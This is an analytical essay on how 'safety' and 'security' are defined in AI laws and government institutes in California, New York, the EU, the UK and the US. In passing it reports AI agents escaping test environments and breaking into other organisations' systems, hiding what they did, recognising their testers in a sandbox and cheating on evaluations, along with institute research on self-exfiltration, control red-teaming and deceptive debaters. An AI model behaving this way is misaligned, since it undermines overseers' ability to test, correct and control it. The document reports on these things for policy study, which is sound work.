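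The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In the new version, the theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as in California.

Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's main requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. From January 2028, large developers there must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect model weights. All three legislatures have put cybersecurity in laws that people generally call AI safety laws.

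California may widen its definition of a safety incident. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanding "safety incident reporting" and letting the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. SB 53 would not require a developer to report such an escape if it hurt nobody and the model did not deceive the developer.

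In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. If so, thefts and break-ins that hurt nobody are useful evidence, but the present definition leaves most of them out.

### How companies sort their own work

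Large developers distinguished protecting weights from limiting misuse before these laws required them to describe either. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 had "security mitigations" against the theft of weights and "deployment mitigations" against misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year set a security standard and a deployment standard for each "AI Safety Level". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it strengthened both kinds of protection by applying the two standards from the same level.

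Both companies used "deployment" roughly where the EU code has "safety", and kept "safety" for the whole framework. This avoids using the same word for the framework and one of its two parts. But "deployment" doesn't obviously cover a model that misbehaves inside the company before its release, a case that SB 53 and the EU code both require developers to consider.

The EU code also separates safety from security in a company's paperwork. Before releasing a model, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that describes its safety mitigations and their limitations. A separate item in the report describes the attackers the company has planned for and how its security mitigations would stop them. The report also has to justify the company's conclusion that the overall risk is acceptable, so the company still has to consider safety and security together.

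When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, offering money to people who found flaws in its software, it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models wrote, unless they also caused a demonstrable security problem in the service. People could report bad model behaviour through a separate form. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. It called this a "model safety bug bounty", although paying people to find attacks is a method from computer security.

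Separate reporting routes make sense because the two kinds of report need different specialists and different standards of proof. An engineer can usually reproduce a software flaw, repair it and check that the repair works. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, and after the model is trained to resist it, a hundred rewordings may still succeed.

Flaws that involve both the model and the software are harder to handle. Suppose someone reports that an instruction hidden in an email made an assistant forward its user's invoices. The flaw is partly in the model, which followed the instruction, and partly in the software, which let it send the invoices without the user's approval. If the report says "the model followed bad instructions", it may go to people who study model behaviour and can't change the assistant's permissions. If it describes a data leak, the security team may restrict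 the permissions without telling the people who train the model.

The EU code leaves open which route such a report should take. It suggests bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release, and separately lists them as a way to test public-facing software. It also directs companies to provide secure channels for reporting security problems. A company could meet all of this with one programme or two. With a single address for reports, and staff who pass each one to every team that needs it, outsiders would not have to guess where to send a report.

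### What has the confusion cost?

Qi and colleagues warn that academics could campaign for "AI safety" rules and expect them to cover attackers, while officials write them only for accidents, without either side noticing the misunderstanding.

Suppose the resulting law requires "safety testing" before a model's release. The drafters have accidents in mind, so the developer puts a million ordinary questions to its model, records very few harmful answers, and passes. Nobody has tried to jailbreak the model or checked who can copy its weights. The academics see "safety testing" in the law and believe they got what they asked for. An open disagreement would probably have come up in a hearing, but everyone agreed on the wording.

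This did not happen in the laws and codes described above, though it is plausible. The EU code has a whole commitment on cybersecurity, and SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois explicitly mention protecting weights. The US research programme that excluded work on adversaries did so in plain words, which suggests that its designers knew the difference.

SB 53's treatment of stolen weights looks more like an example, because a serious theft can fall outside a reporting rule with "safety" in its name. But the drafters had not overlooked theft. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the definition already mentioned weights when late amendments added the condition about death or bodily injury. New York's legislators first passed a broader rule, then made the same change. Both legislatures were deciding when to require a report, and a clearer definition of "safety"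 would not have prevented those decisions. The word may have made an injury condition seem natural, but the texts alone can't show that.

The best documented gap between safety rules and security is outside AI. American makers of medical devices already followed safety rules but still needed separate guidance on cybersecurity. This supports Qi and colleagues' general worry that a safety rule may not ensure security, but it does not show that misunderstanding the words caused the gap.

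Arguments over scope have also taken up officials' time. Qi and colleagues report that a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, "hotly debated" what NIST's new AI Safety Institute should cover. Some speakers worried about expanding the definition of AI safety, while others thought the institute could not do its job without a broad one. The time lost was modest, and an institute with a different name would also have had to settle its scope.

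The evidence that confusing the two words leads to misdirected rules is weaker. The European lawyer who wrote *For Policy's Sake* has repeatedly seen regulators put safety and security "into one conceptual bucket". The lawyer worries that they may then treat attacks staged by testers purely as a security exercise, when the purpose may be to prevent harm to people. Most of the policymakers the lawyer had spoken to had not heard of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and thought of alignment as "some sort of security ideal". This is useful testimony from someone close to the process, but the lawyer does not identify a rule that went wrong because of the confusion.

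The lawyer's own attempt to sort the AI Act's articles into safety and security shows how hard the two are to separate. The lawyer assigns the articles on transparency and human oversight to safety, and describes Article 15 as the core of the Act's security obligations. But Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness as well as cybersecurity. An inaccurate medical system could harm patients through wrong diagnoses without any attacker being involved. A company that gave the whole article to its cybersecurity team might leave those diagnoses unchecked.

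It is easier to predict that companies will duplicate work than to document it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicted that the original New York deadline would lead companies to design their procedures around that state's rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* said the amendment might make it easier to comply in several states at once. Both discussed the burden of differing laws, which would remain even if every state used "safety" and "security" the same way.

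Better evidence may be slow to appear, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the reports. Outsiders will be able to learn something about the incidents that met the legal definition, but not whether a company first sent a report to the wrong team or how many stolen models have not yet hurt anyone.

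## Why did the UK rename its institute, and what changed?

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and promised that its work would not change. But in the same announcement, the government gave the institute a new team on crime and removed bias from its list of subjects. Most of the institute's other research continued, including its work on loss of control, which some commentators thought the government had dropped.

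### The definitions of 2023

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives working definitions and notes that people disagreed about several of the terms. It defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". The harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world.

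AI security was much narrower. It meant protecting AI models and systems from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The government put both subjects in the institute's scope.

Bengio and colleagues later used a similar pair of definitions. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because the institute was to house the secretariat for the first version of their report.

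The founding paper listed four areas in which the institute would test advanced models. The first was how much a model could help criminals and terrorists, for example with cybercrime, chemistry or large-scale disinformation. The second was its effect on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to trust in democratic institutions. The third was how well a model's safeguards withstood attempts to break them. The fourth was whether people might lose control of a model, for example because it could deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers.

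National security was part of the plan from the start. The government argued that only a state could run some of the tests, because they required very sensitive knowledge, and it promised the institute would draw on defence and intelligence specialists. But the plan was much wider, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

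### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and the development of chemical and biological weapons.

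A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Yet Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

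Nearly everything on Kyle's list counted as AI *safety* under the institute's own 2023 definitions. Only a cyberattack aimed at an AI system would count as AI security, so a terrorist who asks a model for help with a nerve agent would be a safety problem. The new name therefore relied on two other meanings of "security", national security and the protection of the public from criminals, both of which the press release mentioned. Someone who knew only the 2023 definition would expect an AI Security Institute to focus on protecting model weights.

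The promise that the work wouldn't change is hard to take literally, since the same press release created a team and excluded bias as a subject. The promise is easier to defend if it meant that the main projects would continue. The founding paper was only a plan, and the institute may not have done much on bias by early 2025. But it had gone beyond planning by inviting grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services used it, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

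The 2023 paper didn't list freedom of speech as a subject, however, so excluding it removed nothing from the programme. The exclusion looks more like reassurance for people who suspected that government research on disinformation would lead to censorship.

### Risks "from the models themselves"

Every example in the Munich announcement involved a person causing harm, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the possibility of "AI running amok". This was a reasonable guess, but the press release introduced the examples with "such as" and ruled out only bias and freedom of speech.

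Kyle cleared this up ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He repeated the list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, then turned to future risks (Kyle, 2025). Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that danger might come from malicious people and also "from the models themselves". He said that nobody yet knew how large these risks were, but that the country must not ignore them. A ministerial statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), repeated the passage and described the institute as critical to this work.

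So loss of control stayed in the institute's remit even with "security" in its name. Loss of control fits the national security sense of the word better than the engineer's sense. If nobody could stop a model that ran part of the electricity grid, it would threaten the country whether or not anyone had planned it. Kyle made a similar connection when he referred to the use of AI in the infrastructure "that keeps our nation secure".

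According to the letter, Kyle's department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and AI assurance means ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

Neither fully replaces the government's 2023 plan for the institute to test the most advanced models for bias. The institute can often examine such models before release. A department that pays for remedies may still not know how biased the next model is.

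### Why "security", and why then?

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He told Onwurah that it brought the institute into line with what the public expected, though he offered no evidence about public expectations. He also linked the change to economic growth. The government argued that businesses and public services would adopt AI faster if people trusted it more.

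The argument about growth is not a reason to prefer either word. In 2023 the previous government made much the same argument about safety, predicting that safer models would "pave the way for increased adoption".

Meyer also suggested that Britain was following the lead of Donald Trump's administration. In his first weeks back in office, Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards. At a summit in Paris a few days before the Munich conference, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Kyle then removed "safety" from the institute's name.

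The exclusion of bias fits this explanation. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published in Washington on the day of the announcement, said some people now took "AI safety" to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. A British minister who wanted American cooperation had a reason to avoid the term.

Still, the case rests on timing. Kyle's announcement, letter and statement do not mention Trump or the Paris declaration's treatment of safety, and the government gave other reasons for refusing to sign. According to The Independent, it said the text lacked "practical clarity" on how the world should govern AI. The government may have wanted both to please Washington and to focus on crime and weapons, so evidence of one motive would not rule out the other.

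### Objections from several directions

Some of the strongest criticism was about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches AI and society, told The Independent he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded it. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. If he is right, the exclusion could undermine the public confidence that Kyle hoped to build.

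Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, warned that if the government paid no attention to the data used to train models, the most powerful internet platforms would choose that data by themselves.

Khlaaf objected instead to the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence services. By then she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. In AI Now's statement, she interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to such uses. She considered the models unfit for them, partly because an enemy could extract sensitive data used to train the models.

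She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating these dangers, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would carry out superficial checks and approve the models too early. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the AI industry. The press release announcing the new name also announced a partnership between the government and the AI company Anthropic.

Two things count against her reading. Kyle said the defence laboratory would help assess the dangerous scientific abilities of AI models, which is different from approving those models for soldiers. The institute had also said at its founding that it would not certify any system as "safe". Her point about independence is harder to answer, since the institute relies on companies for access to their models.

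The Center for AI Policy saw a different "potentially dangerous narrowing". It feared the institute would study only harm with a clear perpetrator and ignore malfunctions in water systems, power grids or financial markets. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane without checking whether it works. Kyle answered part of this objection in his letter to Onwurah ten days later, though he wrote more about uncontrolled models than about ordinary faults.

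But the Center for AI Policy also thought that the change might be in name only, and that arguing over names was a waste of time. It thought such institutes should keep working on both misuse and technical failures, whatever they were called.

Others also saw more continuity than change, though they disagreed about whether that was good. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government was "doubling down" on a concern with risk that had always been too narrow. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. Dan Raywood, a cybersecurity journalist, called the change "more than a new name" and welcomed it as a chance for government departments to work together.

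The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the change in its database of AI policies in almost the opposite way from the critics. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry added in July, attributes the new name to a "broader mandate" that extended the original work on safety to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. Kyle had instead spoken of a clearer focus on existing priorities.

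The institute's founding paper contradicts the OECD entry on this. It put both safety and security in scope in 2023, and cybercrime was among the first things the institute planned to test for. The entry also dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early. The analyst may have assumed from the name that an institute for "safety" could not have worked on attackers. The criminal misuse team was new, but the entry records only additions, so it omits that the institute dropped bias from its scope.

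### The research before and after

The best evidence about the institute's work is *Our Research Agenda*, which it published under its new name, the AI Security Institute. The agenda's topics match the 2023 plan fairly well.

| Planned in 2023 | Agenda after the renaming | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| How much models help malicious people | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Crime has a team of its own |
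| Effects on society | Societal resilience, human influence | No research area for bias or discrimination |
| Strength of safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Little change |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | More work on prevention, in addition to testing |

("Dual-use science" covers scientific abilities that could help develop medicines or weapons.)

The criminal misuse team wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without detection by its internal controls. It reworded these to create a larger set, which it put to various models. Another language model then classified each answer as a substantial reply, an insubstantial reply or a refusal.

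This measures how willing a model is to help, but not how useful that help would be to a criminal. The institute therefore planned studies comparing people who used a model with people who had only internet search. It also acknowledged that the tests covered only text and did not include follow-up questions, which a real criminal could ask.

The institute still studies loss of control after the rename. Its research agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing.

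The autonomous systems team uses methods from safety engineering to decide what to test. One is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson developed. The control team works more like a security department. It assumes that a model may try to do harm and stages attacks to test whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it.

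In one example, the institute sketched how a company might justify letting an AI agent work inside the company's own systems. The company would first need evidence that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability to leak data. It would then have to show that its protections worked at least as well in real use as in the test. Finally, it would have to use the test results to make a cautious estimate of the chance of a leak. The argument fails if any step fails. For instance, if the model hid its abilities from the testers, the protections would look stronger than they were.

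The alignment team's work is even further from ordinary crime. It studies how to keep AI systems honest as they approach and pass human ability. The team looks for mathematical guarantees that a system will be honest if its training has converged, and for evidence that training does converge. In one of its methods, two AI systems debate a question so that a human can judge the answer. A known difficulty is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would take impractically long to refute it.

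This is recognisably the worry about superintelligence that the phrase "AI safety" first referred to, and a team at the AI Security Institute is working on it.

The agenda includes risks to society, so Meyer's report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" was too sweeping. It lists societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, with plans to study how people come to rely too much on AI, how AI affects jobs, and whether many AI agents trading together could make markets unstable. It also covers harm to people's health from unreliable answers, which is an ordinary safety problem because nobody intends the harm.

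A separate group studies how AI can influence people. In one experiment, two players chat, and the first has to work out the second's gender. The second has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. Either player may be an AI. The researchers want to know how well a model can read and manipulate people, and whether some groups are easier to deceive than others.

The agenda justifies this experiment partly by citing loss of control, because a model might escape oversight by deceiving its overseers. A study of social effects can therefore also count as a study of security, which may have helped such work fit under the new name. However, the founding paper had already listed deception among the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

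The agenda does not treat bias as a separate topic. A study of which groups are easiest to deceive comes close, but it would not show whether a model gives worse medical advice to women or recommends harsher sentences for black defendants.

### Publications, grants and money

The institute's publications broadly follow the agenda. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, and tests of autonomy. The institute says these tests include simplified versions of self-replication and of AI speeding up AI research. The House of Lords Library quotes the report's finding that some of the abilities a model would need "to evade human control are improving".

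In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an experiment on its own defences. Its researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop the agent from learning about or affecting anything outside it. They reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that recognises its testers may behave better than usual, so the institute needs a security technique, keeping secrets from the agent, to make a safety test reliable.

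The newspaper Eastern Eye reported in 2026 that models in other tests had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden what they were doing, all without being told to.

The institute also continued its research on society. It published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and it analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use. Following Kyle's order to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", the institute tested the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks and published the results on its website. They did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

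The institute's grants changed too, though the figures don't allow a close comparison. Before the renaming, it had invited proposals on social effects. After becoming the AI Security Institute, it reported more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, including safeguards, alignment and control. This suggests that outside researchers could get funding from the institute to work on misaligned models, even though some people thought it had lost interest in them. It doesn't show how much the institute would have spent on bias.

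Funding for the institute itself is harder to trace. In 2023 the government invested an initial £100 million in the taskforce that became the institute, and promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million, but this had to cover tests of advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Neither announcement gives the institute's own share, so they don't show whether it received more money because of the new name.

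The institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, which is large for a body of its kind. In its agenda, it leaves out the details of its research on dual-use science, which it describes as too sensitive to publish in full. Even before the turn to security, the founding paper limited what the institute would share to what it could share safely.

Ministers went on using both "safety" and "security". When the trends report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of keeping "trust and safety front and centre", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In an October 2025 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, Baroness Lloyd listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and crime. In January 2026 the government told the House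 of Lords that the institute's work would cover possible routes to superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief.

### A warning from the Security Institute

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was mainly about AI companies' increasing use of AI to build their next models, which the Munich announcement had not mentioned. The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

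Burnham read the directors' conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

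The letter also dealt with security in the narrower sense. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

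In a year, the tasks become about 2.8 times as long if their length doubles every eight months (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), and about 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five. AI could therefore become able to carry out an attack that needs a day of skilled work much sooner than a defender relying on the older eight-month figure would expect.

Burnham also moved between the two subjects. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He also called on governments to agree that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on what his office called "AI safety", and the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

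He proposed four principles. The first was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concerned openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Only the last, which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", mentions such people, who were the main focus of the 2025 announcement.

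### What the name cannot explain

By late 2026, the government was relying on its Security Institute for advice about AI safety. The new name made some difference, but it did not cause everything that happened after February 2025.

The clearest changes are that the institute stopped working on bias and gained a criminal misuse team. Both came in the same announcement as the new name, but Kyle stated each decision explicitly and could have made either without renaming the institute. An AI Safety Institute could have set up a team on crime, since its founding definition of safety included deliberate harm. The ministers who took over after the change of government in July 2024 had not written the founding paper and may have had different priorities from the start.

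Changes in the models are an obvious cause of the growth in research on loss of control. In 2023, a model's escape from its developers was largely hypothetical. By 2026, agents from leading companies were breaking into other organisations' computers, and Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute would have had reason to study this under any name. The agenda attributes changes in its programme both to shifts in AI's abilities and risks and to governments' priorities.

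The new name also did not settle how much access the institute would have to companies' models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. They also describe the institute's remit as that of a "security research body" and argue that it would need a wider mandate to help build a British industry of independent AI testers.

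According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked leading American companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. The new name did not prevent this dispute, though Kyle may have hoped that dropping "safety" would keep Washington friendly. Nobody knows whether the institute would have waited longer under its old name.

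## What happened to "safety" in the names of other institutes?

The United States and the international network of AI institutes followed Britain in dropping "safety" from their names, but neither replaced it with "security". The US centre has changed its name twice since June 2025; one name refers to standards and innovation, and the other also includes "super intelligence". The network now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science. Most other national institutes have kept "safety".

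### A planned name that kept the word

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, was created during Joe Biden's presidency. It tested new models and worked with their developers on standards. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the Trump administration would change the name within days. One of its two sources had seen an early draft of a press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

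On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" but does not explain what was wrong with "safety", which appears only in the old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. He did not say which regulations he meant, and the institute's arrangements with AI companies had been voluntary under Biden too.

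If Axios's sources were right, the administration was willing to keep "safety" until a few days before it dropped the word. It may have settled the centre's duties separately from its name, though an early draft is weak evidence of what officials finally decided.

### Six tasks, mostly about security

Lutnick gave the centre six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
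- Make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and test models for abilities that may threaten national security.
- Assess American and "adversary" systems, the use of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors.
- Develop and run tests with other parts of government, including the defence department and the intelligence agencies.
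- Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

Although the new name avoided the word "security", the word appears throughout the tasks. The first task is about protecting AI systems, while the second is about protecting the country. An "adversary" on this list is a rival state, and the AI system itself may be the threat. For example, if an American hospital installs a Chinese model with a backdoor, the supplier is the attacker.

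The centre was to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable", but he may have meant risks that testers can show directly, for example by giving a model 50 hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. That would leave out much of the older worry about systems that do not exist yet. But more risks become demonstrable as models improve. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so at least that kind of uncontrolled behaviour was demonstrable.

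The British government had said explicitly that danger might come from the models themselves. Lutnick's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. The fourth task clearly covers a Chinese model that hides what it is doing, but an American model that does the same is covered only if someone decides that it threatens national security or treats it as a system security problem.

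The centre has looked at misbehaving models anyway. Its website features a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Cheating on a test is close to reward hacking, one of the five accident problems illustrated with the cleaning robot.

The closest comparison with the centre's earlier aims is a joint statement that the US institute and its foreign counterparts issued in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce harm. Its priorities already included testing and guidance. The statement did not mention rival states or resistance to regulation, but ten governments writing together were unlikely to include one country's complaints about the others' laws.

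MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That description fits the testing and voluntary agreements, but it fits the sixth task less well, because opposing other countries' rules is a different job from finding common ways to test models.

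### "Super intelligence"

The centre's second renaming followed a dispute about the term "artificial intelligence" rather than "safety". *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the name change to a speech at the United Nations about a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

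The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but kept the definition already in US law, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so email spam filters now count as super intelligence.

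This usage is awkward for people who work on AI safety, a field that developed around an older and much stronger sense of "superintelligence". A federal grant for "super intelligence safety" could now pay for either a more reliable spam filter or research on how humanity might keep control of AI more capable than itself. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

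Not everyone adopted the new term. Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would not call AI "SI" either. Federal agencies mostly complied, but when the Department of Energy announced research awards for "Super Intelligence", half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names.

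NIST's centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Replacing only the banned words would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The longer name puts innovation before standards and keeps "AI" in the abbreviation, where it now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

The change probably took place between 29 September and 12 October 2026. The later date comes from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which uses the new name. NIST acted quickly elsewhere on its website. Its *Super intelligence* (2017), a guide to the agency's AI work that predates the order by nine years, had its new title by the afternoon of 30 September.

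The centre's duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that "NIST staff" now do the work that Lutnick had assigned to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of the agency. The list keeps the focus on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples. It also still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump had by then renamed the Department of War.

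### Larger changes between the renamings

The most important changes to the centre's work happened between June 2025 and the order on super intelligence, while its name stayed the same. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

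Then in June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while the government put another executive order on AI into effect.

Politicians from both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 30 June to ask for the reports to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and why it no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

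Khanna's example is revealing because the centre's fourth task mentions "malign foreign influence". Describing the work as a matter of security and foreign rivals did not keep the results public, though one might expect this administration to value such findings.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in an article ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that Burns's successor had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. The centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

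In October, Reuters had relayed a similar account from The Information, a news site. The administration reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might change or play down findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding, but the pause in publication makes any such change harder to detect.

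Saying that the centre "stopped publishing" is also a little too broad. On 24 November, it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide, for public comment. Its website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so at least one review appeared around the time of the instruction or later. The restriction seems to apply mainly to results for particular models. A guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that people get from AI, is useful to other testers, but a hospital or a police force can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

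The British and American bodies have done some of the same work under different names. Both tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST also reports an agreement for the centre to help test AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying. Such tests could find accidental faults as well as security weaknesses.

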